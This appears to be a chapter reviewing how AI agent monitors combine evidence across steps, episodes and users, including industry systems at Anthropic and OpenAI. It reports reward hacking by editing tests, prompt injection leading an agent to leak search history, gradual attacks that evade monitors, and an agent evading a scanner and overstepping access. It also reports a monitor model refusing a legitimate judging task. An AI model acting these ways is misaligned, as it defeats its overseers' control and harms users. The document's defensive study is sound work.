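| Safeguard | Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, checking each user message | 29.5% | 55.5% |
| TrajSafe's model before reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 15.1% |
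| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% |

All these safeguards read the full conversation, so the table does not show how much reading it helps. The last two rows use the same underlying model and have the same text available, so the difference between them comes from training. Without the branching conversations, reinforcement learning reduced harmful answers only to 20.5%. TrajSafe learns from the outcome of an entire episode but acts before each response, so a designer can train a safeguard on a larger unit than the one at which it intervenes.

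TrajSafe also reduced harmful answers from 73% to 15% on scenarios from a separate benchmark. The users in all these tests were language models that followed prepared plans, but a person who noticed the interventions might change tactics.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, instead used TACIT, a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a transcript. A small classifier turns this activity into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers suspected that existing safety classifiers contain useful evidence that does not reach their final answers.

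The test used 180 pairs of transcripts with identical messages and final actions, which differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. In one example, the harmless version has a login tool with inputs called "username" and "password". In the unsafe version, the inputs are called "u" and "p" with no explanation, so the agent cannot be sure which one should receive the secret. The final answers of three safety classifiers identified the unsafe transcript no better than chance. A simple measurement of the same models' internal activity identified it in up to 94% of pairs. In Xu's terms, this looks like a failure of utilisation.

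On six collections of agent transcripts, the best version of TACIT had a *macro-F1* score of 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing classifier. Macro-F1 combines precision and detection rate, and gives safe and unsafe transcripts equal weight. When Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT on collections left out of its training, its lead shrank from 23.9 points to 4.6 (65.7 against 61.1). Most of the advantage therefore came from training on similar data. All the systems read whole transcripts, so this comparison also doesn't show whether reading the whole transcript helps.

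In a smaller but more relevant experiment, the researchers revealed two transcripts piece by piece and recorded TACIT's score after each piece. In one transcript, a user asks for a note about a budget. The note contains a request to email the user's search history to a stranger, and the agent complies. The score was 0.31 after the user's question and 0.98 after the agent had searched for the note, before it sent anything.

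In the other transcript, a patient asks for help with the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without permission. TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's question, before the agent had acted. With a threshold of 0.5, TACIT would have interrupted an agent that might still have behaved well. Pramod and colleagues found the same weakness with refusals.

Reading more can also make a verdict worse, as the other classifiers' scores show. In the budget example, LlamaGuard3's score crossed its threshold while the agent was retrieving the search history, but fell back to 0.15 when the agent sent it. In the implant example, AgentDoG scored 1.00 immediately after the agent changed the settings and 0.00 at the end of the episode. A monitor that gave only a final verdict would have lost both warnings, while one that kept its highest score would have preserved them. Two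 transcripts cannot show how common this is, especially since they were chosen from cases that two of the classifiers had missed.

### When longer transcripts make monitors worse

Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier piece of text in the current calculation. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so irrelevant text can reduce the influence of the passage that matters. If a relevant passage gets 50 times as much weight as an ordinary one, it receives half of the total among 50 ordinary passages but only 5% among 950. This is a rough picture, because real models have many attention mechanisms working in parallel and can learn to focus more sharply. A long transcript also contains more harmless details that happen to look odd.

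In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on transcripts of an agent that pays a user's debts. They varied the transcripts' length from under 10,000 to more than 50,000 tokens, mostly by adding harmless email and file searches. Each faulty transcript had a harmless counterpart. The faults included a payment to a misspelled address and a large forbidden transfer split into three small ones.

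Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as the monitor, gave short faulty transcripts clearly higher suspicion scores than short harmless ones. Above 50,000 tokens, the average difference almost disappeared. For some of the longer transcripts, monitors even gave the harmless ones higher scores. The difference shrank most steeply for misspelled addresses and split payments, where the monitor had to find or combine scattered facts.

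The researchers then split the work between two model calls. The first read the whole record and listed the relevant facts, and the second judged only this list. For most faults, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even in the longest records.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work. The extracting model had separate instructions for each type of fault, while the ordinary monitor was only asked in general terms to look for suspicious behaviour, and was told that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. Xu's privacy experiments showed that telling a monitor what to check can improve it considerably, so some of the gain probably came from better instructions.

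The ordinary monitor did poorly at every length on two of the four types of fault, so length was not the only difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of the split-payment transcripts below 40,000 tokens, apparently because it treated the task as a request to help with money laundering. Researchers who count such refusals as misses need to report them separately, since better wording may fix them even if a shorter transcript doesn't.

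Xu also tested how transcript length affects monitors. When the transcript grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved. The length at which a transcript becomes too long to monitor therefore depends on the monitor. An operator can find a particular monitor's limit by placing known faults at the beginning, middle and end of increasingly long transcripts, and including harmless versions to measure false alarms.

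### Windows, running summaries and staged reading

Several designs let a monitor use earlier evidence without reading a long transcript all at once. Suppose the shop's refund agent works on an order for 200 steps.

With *overlapping windows*, the monitor works as follows:

1. It reads steps 1–40 and gives a verdict on that span.
2. It moves forward by 20 steps, reads steps 21–60 and gives another verdict.
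3. It continues until it has read steps 161–200, which makes nine verdicts in total.

The overlap ensures that any two steps up to 20 apart appear together in at least one window. Without it, a payment at step 40 and the message that explains it at step 41 would always fall in different windows. With the overlap, the monitor reads 360 steps' worth of text instead of 200.

A verdict for each span also tells a reviewer roughly where to look, and clean steps in other spans cannot hide a clear fault. However, false alarms accumulate over the nine verdicts. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 9% of harmless episodes would have at least one. Windows also miss combinations of distant steps. If the agent pays $180 for the same coat at steps 12, 90 and 170, no window contains more than one payment.

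A *running summary* can connect these payments:

1. The monitor reads the first 20 steps and writes down the facts that may matter later, such as "coat, refund limit $200, paid $180".
2. It reads the next 20 steps together with this summary, judges them and updates the summary.
3. The second payment, at step 90, falls in the block of steps 81–100. The monitor reads this block after step 100, adds the payment to the summary and gets a total of $360, which is over the limit. It can then raise the alarm 70 steps before the third payment.

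In this design, the monitor reads each step only once, though it rereads the summaries. The weakness is that it has to decide what matters before it knows how the episode will continue. If it rewrites the summary after every 20 steps, a fact from the first block has to survive nine rewrites. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping the fact, the fact has only about an 83% chance of reaching the end. A list that the monitor can add to but not rewrite avoids this gradual loss, though it grows with the episode.

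Yang and colleagues also found that their extracting model described split payments so neutrally that the judging model sometimes missed the problem. A summary should therefore record relationships as well as facts, for example that three payments belong to the same order and together exceed its limit. It should also give step numbers so that the judging model can check the original text.

*Staged reading* uses a cheap monitor to select episodes for a more careful one. Suppose the cheap monitor flags 95% of bad episodes and 5% of good ones. The careful monitor then flags 90% of the bad episodes and 2% of the good ones that it receives. If their errors are independent:

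1. The two stages together detect 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86% of bad episodes.
2. The false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%.
3. If 1 episode in 10,000 is bad, precision is about 8%. Using the careful monitor on every episode would detect 90% of bad episodes, but with a precision of only about 0.4%.
4. If a careful reading costs 50 times as much as a cheap one, the staged system costs about 7% as much as reading every episode carefully.

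The gain in precision depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the cheap monitor also flags every good episode that the careful one would wrongly flag, the false-alarm rate remains 2%, and the first stage saves money without improving precision.

The first stage also limits what the whole system can find. A lightweight monitor that scores each payment separately will approve all three payments for the coat, so the more thorough second-stage monitor will never read the episode. Keeping a running total for each order would take almost no compute and would send that episode to the second stage as soon as the total passed $200.

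## Experiments that compare many episodes with one another

Some failures are easier to find in a collection of transcripts than in any one of them. According to Xu, Stein and colleagues (2026) pooled evidence over sets of 10 to 600 agent transcripts to look for two kinds of failure. In *distributed abuse*, someone spreads a harmful project over many episodes. In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by editing the tests that its code has to pass.

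Stein and colleagues argue from the theory of hyperproperties that a judge that reads one transcript at a time must miss failures that exist only across runs. They are right about those failures, but much reward hacking isn't of this kind. If an agent deletes a failing test, its own transcript shows the deletion. Other transcripts might still help a monitor recognise the deletion as a hack, but the theory doesn't establish how much.

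Xu also describes work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on attackers who spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors were still easy to evade when they received more of the raw history. A monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes did much better, and an ensemble that included it reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

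A collection can also span several users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that analyzes groups of users together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, because attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. The monitor's advantage narrowed when harmless traffic became very large. One likely reason is that the number of transcript pairs that could look related by chance grows with the square of the traffic. If one in a million pairs of harmless transcripts looks related, 1,000 transcripts produce about 0.5 false links and a million transcripts produce about 500,000.

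Linking accounts by the content of an attack avoids a weakness of per-user totals. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the right total for a person who uses several accounts. If the shop's customer with five lost parcels had reported each from a different account, the shop would see five customers with one lost parcel each, however many transcripts it stored.

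### Contrasting the transcripts in a group

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, measured how much reading other transcripts helps a monitor detect reward hacks. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 synthetic transcripts of coding agents, of which 268 contain a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. A monitor looked for hacks in either a single transcript or a group of five or ten. Even when it read a group, it gave a separate verdict on each episode.

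The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on transcripts in groups. The paper defines these figures as macro-F1 scores, which also depend on false alarms, though it calls them detection rates and in places treats 63% as the share of hacks found. Tossing a coin for each transcript would score about 50%, so 45% suggests that the monitor called nearly everything clean. With TRACE's mix of transcripts, a monitor with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about one in three.

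Claude Opus 4.5 was cautious when it judged transcripts one at a time. Every transcript it flagged contained a hack, but it missed most of the hacks. When it judged them in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points, more than any other model's.

It is less clear why the groups helped. In reinforcement learning, a group usually consists of several attempts at one task, so a hack stands out against honest solutions to the same problem. TRACE's transcripts, however, each have their own scenario. The monitor may have learned from the other transcripts what ordinary coding looks like, or merely inferred from them that something in the group was wrong. When 90% of a group of ten is clean, exactly one transcript contains a hack, so looking for the odd one out is a good strategy.

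All the models named the type of hack more reliably when 90% of the transcripts in a group were clean than when 25% were. Increasing the group from one transcript to five brought most of the benefit, and increasing it to ten added little. The models did well on mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, but poorly on hacks that require an understanding of purpose to recognize, such as the use of leaked information. They also judged some hacks to be clean because the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

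Comparison can introduce errors. Xu cites a study by Tripathi and colleagues (2025) in which irrelevant features reversed about 35% of judgements that compared two answers, but only 9% of judgements that scored each answer separately. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from finding a hack, so the size of the effect may be different when monitors compare episodes.

### Finding a pattern that nobody specified

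Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten transcripts because several models could read no more at once. An operator with thousands of episodes has to reduce them to something countable first. For the shop's refund agent, the procedure could work like this:

1. **Describe each episode.** A language model or a set of rules turns the transcript into a short description, such as "damage claim, agent asked for a second photo, agent refused".
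2. **Turn the descriptions into features.** These can be yes-or-no answers ("Did the agent refuse?") or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Group the episodes.** The common *k-means* method starts with k centres and assigns each episode to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.
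4. **Compare frequencies with a baseline period.** The operator assigns new episodes to the existing groups and counts them. Making new groups every week would change the categories along with the counts.
5. **Correct for the number of groups.** Among hundreds of groups, some will grow by chance.
6. **Open examples.** A reader looks at episodes from the groups that grew and decides whether anything is wrong.

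Suppose 3 of every 1,000 runs fall into the group "agent refused after a second photo" at baseline, but 12 of 1,000 do this week. If runs are independent and the true rate is still 3 in 1,000, a count of 12 or more would occur by chance about 7 times in 100,000. With 500 groups tested, the operator should expect about 0.04 such false findings (500 × 0.00007). A count of 11 would be less convincing, because the expected number of false findings would rise to about 0.15.

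This calculation treats the baseline rate as known. If it came from only 1,000 earlier runs, three of which showed the pattern, the evidence is far weaker. The two periods then contain 15 cases in total, and if nothing changed, each case is equally likely to fall in either period. At least 12 of the 15 fall in the later period about 1.8% of the time, so 500 such groups could produce up to nine false findings on average. With a baseline of 10,000 runs and 30 cases, that average is about 0.13.

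The runs must also be independent. If one customer started ten of the twelve conversations, the shop has mostly learned about that customer. Counting customers instead of runs avoids this mistake.

The last step requires a person or a capable model, but they don't have to read much. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups responses by their gradients, which describe how training on each response would change the model. A language model standing in for an expert then labels the 16 responses nearest each group's centre as reward hacking or not. The other responses get a score based on their distance from the centres. This saves a lot of work, but even when the responses near a group's centre are all alike, those at its edge can differ.

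### Taxi and its five production cases

Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system that groups single steps instead of whole episodes. A step is a message, a tool call or a result. Taxi computes an embedding for every step, and in its simplest version k-means sorts the steps into groups. A language model then names each group after reading a small sample from near its centre. Because no language model has to read every transcript, as happens in some other systems, Taxi can process millions of steps cheaply. (Others, such as Anthropic's Clio, have a model read every conversation or a sample.)

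In a more careful version, a coding agent revises these groups after reading examples from the centre and edge of each. It splits groups that mix different activities and merges those that overlap. It can also define groups by text patterns, which work well for error messages and other standard phrases. The result is a *taxonomy*, a tree of named groups to which Taxi assigns later steps.

Dar reports five production cases in which this grouping exposed a fault:

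| Case | What a single run showed | What the group showed |
|---|---|---|
| Expired credential | A login to an outside service failed | One revoked access token was causing failures in many unrelated runs |
| Scope violation | The agent completed its task but also investigated things outside the stated target | Many runs overstepped in the same way |
| Broken search tool | A search found nothing | The tool was rejecting valid search patterns |
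| Redundant lookup | The agent looked up a fact about the infrastructure | Runs repeated this avoidable lookup thousands of times |
| Missing program | The agent tried a tool several times and gave up | Nobody had installed the tool |

These cases differ in how necessary it was to examine the episodes as a group. Only the redundant lookups were harmless individually but a problem in total. An episode-level monitor could have caught the scope violations, since each transcript contained both the permitted target and the steps beyond it. But somebody would first have had to think of checking for this, and a monitor that checked only whether the task succeeded would have passed these runs. The expired credential also caused a visible error in every affected run, but comparing the runs let the team fix one cause instead of investigating many failures separately.

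All five cases are anecdotes from the company that develops Taxi. Dar does not report how many groups users opened without finding anything, or whether a monitor reading the transcripts one by one would have found the same faults.

In a larger demonstration on public data, four agents judged 2,737 warnings from a program that searches code for security flaws, which produced 10,515 runs. All four misjudged 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project. The comparison drew attention to that project, but Dar had to examine its code to see that it looked vulnerable and that the benchmark's labels may have been wrong instead of the agents. Without that project, the agents still shared 309 errors, compared with about 65 expected.

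Unusual behaviour was a poor sign of failure in this test. The runs with the least typical sequences of steps mostly ended in correct verdicts about test files and other code that no customer would run.

### Testing whether the model has changed

When a pattern becomes more common, an operator may want to know whether the model itself has changed. This matters especially to companies that rent models from a provider, which may update or compress a model without telling them.

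Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a *two-sample test*. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service in question, then asks whether both sets of responses could have come from the same source. The reference can also be the same service at an earlier date. The test compares how similar responses are within each set and between the sets:

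difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose an agent answers a complaint with "refund" 80% of the time and "credit" 20% of the time, and an update makes the two answers equally likely. Let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average similarity is 0.68 within the old set, 0.50 within the new set and 0.50 between them. The difference between the sets is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Without a change, it would be zero apart from random variation. To estimate this variation, the tester can shuffle the responses between the sets many times and recalculate the difference each time.

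Two paragraph-length responses almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which they had the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 served models that deviated from the versions Meta had published.

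*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers. One reseller's answers under the names GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

Newer methods have made frequent testing affordable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. In tests on small changes to five open models, their method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing and 50% for guessing. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the services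 they could reach through one large gateway reported the token probabilities that the method needs.

Researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run hourly, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each service, so they flagged a change only after a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

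*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. To find prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, it sends random prompts three times each at the lowest *temperature*, the setting that controls how much a model varies its answers, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model can strongly affect which token it picks. If two tokens are equally likely and an update raises the score of one by 0.02, its probability goes from 50% to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.01.

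This approach costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 services. They cite Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure faults, which went undetected for weeks, as an example of why users need such checks.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses another regularity to detect substituted models. When asked to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, a model tends to choose some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. Five such questions and 250 requests in total were enough to detect substitutes at high rates across 240 pairs of models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per test for the four models priced. Like the highest-score rule for responses, the method gives most weight to the questions with the strongest evidence, so it can detect a substitute that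 differs on only one question. For some models, however, changing a setting raised an alarm even though the model was the same.

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. An agent that prefers the number 7 to the number 4 after an update may treat customers exactly as before. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the advertised model.

### Where comparison with a baseline fails

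A pattern can become more common in real episodes just because customers make different requests. Fixed prompts avoid this problem because they stay the same. Suppose the refusal after a second photo occurs in 1.5% of return requests and nowhere else. If returns rise from 20% to 80% of all requests after Christmas, the pattern goes from 3 to 12 in every 1,000 runs, as in the earlier example, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The shop can avoid mistaking this for a change in the agent by comparing returns only with earlier returns.

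Dar's demonstration suggests this problem is serious. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of steps, runs by two models on the same security warning had a similarity of 0.58. Runs by one model on two different warnings had a similarity of 0.29, hardly more than the 0.23 for unrelated runs. The user's request may therefore affect an agent's record more than the underlying model does.

Comparing episodes with a baseline won't reveal a fault that was present throughout the baseline period, such as an agent that has always shortchanged customers. A fault that began partway through the period can also be missed. Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 3 to 12 per 1,000 halfway through. The expected count per 1,000 is then 7.5, and chance alone produces 12 or more about 8% of the time, so nobody would notice the fault among 500 groups. Tests that compare neighbouring days can similarly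 miss slow changes in a model, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM. Comparing with an outside reference, such as Meta's published model, avoids this problem.

Old categories can hide new behaviour too. When Taxi groups steps by embedding, it assigns every new step to the nearest existing group, even if the step resembles none of them. Dar lists outdated taxonomies among the system's limitations. Later stages also can't recover information that the first stage leaves out. If descriptions of refunds omit the amounts, no grouping of those descriptions will show that the amounts were wrong.

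These comparisons also miss rare events, but for a different reason. With 500 groups and a limit of 0.05 expected false findings, a single event among 1,000 runs stands out only if its normal rate is below 1 in 10 million, and no realistic baseline could establish a rate that low. A single transfer of $18,000, which a response-level monitor could catch, would not stand out from the other payments.

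Comparing episodes in groups also finds problems late. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a week and compares them every Sunday, all 12 customers in the example will have received their refusals by then. Checking every day shortens the wait, but each check covers fewer cases and adds another chance of a false alarm.

Once a group of runs has exposed a fault, Taxi lets the team write a check for individual runs, such as a rule that the agent must call a certain tool. This check can catch later cases sooner. The team can attach examples of runs known to be bad, and if the check fails to flag one of them, Taxi reports an error in the check instead of a pass.

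## Monitoring systems in use: how they combine units

Taxi's users turn a pattern found in many runs into a check on single runs, and large AI companies combine units in similar ways when they monitor their own models. Almost all public information about these monitors comes from the companies themselves. They choose which results to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the figures, so these results are weaker evidence than those from experiments with public data.

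### Anthropic's summaries of one user's activity

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. Sumers and colleagues wanted to catch not only harm that appears in aggregate but also kinds of harm that nobody had foreseen. They therefore added *hierarchical summarisation*, which works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. It reduces the user's input and Claude's output, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
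2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on what the user does and what harm could result, and cites typical interactions.
3. The instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the user's activity to one of them.
4. A person reads the reports that the model has classed as potentially harmful. If the reviewer agrees that a report points to a violation, he or she opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban.

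Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 50,000 tokens each. Together they come to 15 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. If each interaction is summarized in 300 tokens, the summaries come to 90,000 tokens, which fits in the model's context window.

The main example is a click farm, a business that defrauds advertisers by producing fake clicks on their adverts. Suppose two customers each ask Claude to make 300 clicks. One is testing the checkout page of her own shop, and the other is clicking on adverts across dozens of websites. Clicking is ordinary, so a classifier might give every click a suspicion score of 0.05. Both customers would have the same highest score, sum and violation rate, so no rule for combining the scores can separate them. Counting clicks doesn't help either, because a busy tester may click more often than a fraudster.

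The customers differ in which buttons they click, but the scores don't include this. A summary such as "user asked Claude to click an advert on a recipe site" does, and the purpose is easy to see after a few dozen such summaries. This is a composed failure whose steps occur in separate episodes.

Reading summaries also helped detect unforeseen harm. Sumers and colleagues told the model to flag plainly harmful activity even if it was not on their list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful use they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

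Anthropic kept its classifiers for single interactions. At launch, they covered harms the company had anticipated, such as creating social-media accounts. The reports on users show where another classifier might be worth building, so a pattern a reviewer finds over weeks can become a check that runs on each request.

### How reliable the summaries were

A detail that the first summary leaves out cannot influence the verdict on the user. Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the company's usage rules, therefore compared summaries with the original interactions, which came from real use and from staff deliberately trying to misuse the system. The team members judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful.

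At those rates, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries with serious inaccuracies and 6 with serious omissions. These errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because hundreds of other summaries show the same thing. But if the evidence lies in one interaction, one bad summary can hide it. Errors may also be more common when a user tries to mislead the summariser. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make that harder.

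The two percentages describe summaries of single interactions and don't measure how often the verdict on a user is right. Sumers and colleagues also compared those verdicts with the judgements of human reviewers and found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but they published no detection rate or precision. Their procedure was better suited to finding false alarms than misses, because reviewers started from the report on a user and opened the original interactions only if the report suggested a violation. If a harmful user's report looked innocent, the reviewers had no reason to open the originals and find the mistake. To measure such misses, the team would have to read the original interactions of some users whose reports were clean.

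Anthropic's Clio also summarises interactions, but then groups them across many users to show what people are using Claude for. Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth and gives a verdict on them. It could therefore catch click fraud run from a single account, but if someone spreads 300 advert clicks over 100 accounts, a report on any one account would probably show nothing suspicious. Clio might still show a growing group of requests to click on adverts.

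### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI's early monitoring of its own agents used the episode as its unit. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read internal coding agents' sessions after the sessions had ended. It checked the agents' tool calls and written reasoning for conflicts with the user's intentions or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

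Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, according to Tarre. That is six or seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to investigate each one. Assuming 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about 1 session in 20,000. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate would be lower than the roughly 1 in 10,500 at which half the alerts were real in the earlier example with a million episodes.

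But a monitor that flags almost nothing will also have few false alarms. OpenAI did not know what share of bad sessions the monitor missed, so the absence of top-severity alerts does not prove that no such cases occurred.

The monitor and the agents also came from the same company, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. OpenAI therefore had several models, including older ones, read each session. Older models may make different mistakes, but they may also be worse at understanding what a newer agent is doing.

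Waiting for the session to end lets the monitor review the whole episode, including anything the agent failed to do, but it delays detection. Suppose an agent works for six hours and does something harmful after ten minutes. The monitor starts reading 5 hours and 50 minutes after the act, and if the case takes up to another half hour to reach a person, the total delay can be 6 hours and 20 minutes. Most of that delay comes from the choice to monitor by episode, whereas in a five-minute session most of it would come from the review process.

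### A monitor that can pause the work

This delay became more serious when OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model repeatedly got round restrictions, in one case by splitting up a login token so that a scanner would not recognise it. The company then paused access and built a monitor that reads the episode as it unfolds. OpenAI explained in July 2026 that this monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

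It makes sense to ask the user, who knows what the task was. But users also want their task finished, and in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, people approved most dangerous commands once approving had become routine. A monitor that pauses sessions too often could therefore train users to ignore it. OpenAI described the first version of its monitor as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but has not said how often it interrupts harmless work.

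To test the monitor, the company recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. With the new safeguards, OpenAI caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. It gave three examples:

- The agent started a second coding agent with a setting that removes safety restrictions, although the task did not require that setting.
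- The agent found that a computing resource had disappeared, and went exploring. It logged in to other machines of its owner without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to log in to colleagues' machines.
- When its commands kept hanging, the agent issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

The label "low severity" is debatable for the last two. The attempts did little damage partly because they failed, and a monitor should recognise an attempt whether or not it succeeds. An episode-level monitor should also be good at finding this kind of exploration, since logging in to a machine is normal and only the task shows that the login was unnecessary.

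The test had other limits. The model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so the number of catches depended partly on whether it misbehaved again. OpenAI also chose only situations in which the model had misbehaved before, so the test could not show how many harmless sessions the monitor would pause. In the weeks after access resumed, the company observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards. This is encouraging, but the new monitor was one of the company's main ways of detecting circumvention, so any that the monitor missed could have gone unnoticed.

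### Four layers that read progressively more

A monitor that can pause an agent helps only if the operator has switched it on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face during internal evaluations for which the misalignment monitors were not active. In August, OpenAI announced more extensive monitoring. SecurityWeek describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anomalies on for further checks. The aim was to alert safety teams within 30 minutes, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*.

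By 29 October, when the company published OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four layers, numbered from 0 to 3:

| Layer | What it reads | What it does with a suspicious case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | Passes it to the reviewer |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Passes it to the investigator |
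| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history, including parts the agent itself no longer has in view | Alerts people, or passes it to layer 3 for sensitive work |
| 3: automated investigation | The transcript together with network logs, other system records and past incidents | Decides whether to alert a person |

The probes are small classifiers that look for patterns in the numbers a model computes while it works. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms, since a case they miss will usually get no further review. They judge a very small unit, but their reading scope is larger, because a model's internal activity at any moment depends on the text before it.

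The reviewer is a language model that works with the same context the agent had when it acted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its use in training the most advanced models and in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In both settings, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI skips the probes for this traffic and has the reviewer check it directly, and the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

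If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases where someone may have to intervene, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to stay in. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it isn't urgent.

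Suppose the shop ran its refund agent under such a system, and the agent copied a list of orders to an outside website. A probe might react to the agent's internal activity as it prepared the request. The reviewer would see the request and the last few steps, but might not know whether the shop had asked for a backup. The investigator could read the full history and establish that nobody had asked for one. The network log would show whether the list had left the shop.

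According to NDTV Profit, alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find recurring failures. One system can thus assess a moment, an episode and a group of episodes.

Coverage varies with the model's capability. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covered every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most work with other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes coverage of most internal and external deployments and all internal tool use.

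### What a random sample adds

The probes may miss a form of misbehaviour that their designers did not anticipate. OpenAI therefore sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains. If a failure that the probes cannot detect happens once, it has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If it happens in 14 separately sampled episodes, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 51% (1 − 0.95^14), and with 59 episodes it is 95%. The sample therefore offers little protection against a single disastrous failure, but it is a good way to discover misbehaviour that recurs often.

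It can also be used to estimate how much the probes miss. Suppose an operator with a million episodes has probes that flag 20,000 of them:

1. Of the other 980,000 episodes, 5% go to the reviewer, which is 49,000.
2. The later layers confirm 300 bad episodes among the 20,000 flagged ones and 10 in the random sample.
3. Each bad episode in the sample stands for 20, so the probes probably missed about 200.
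4. The probes therefore caught about 300 of 500 bad episodes, a detection rate of 60%.

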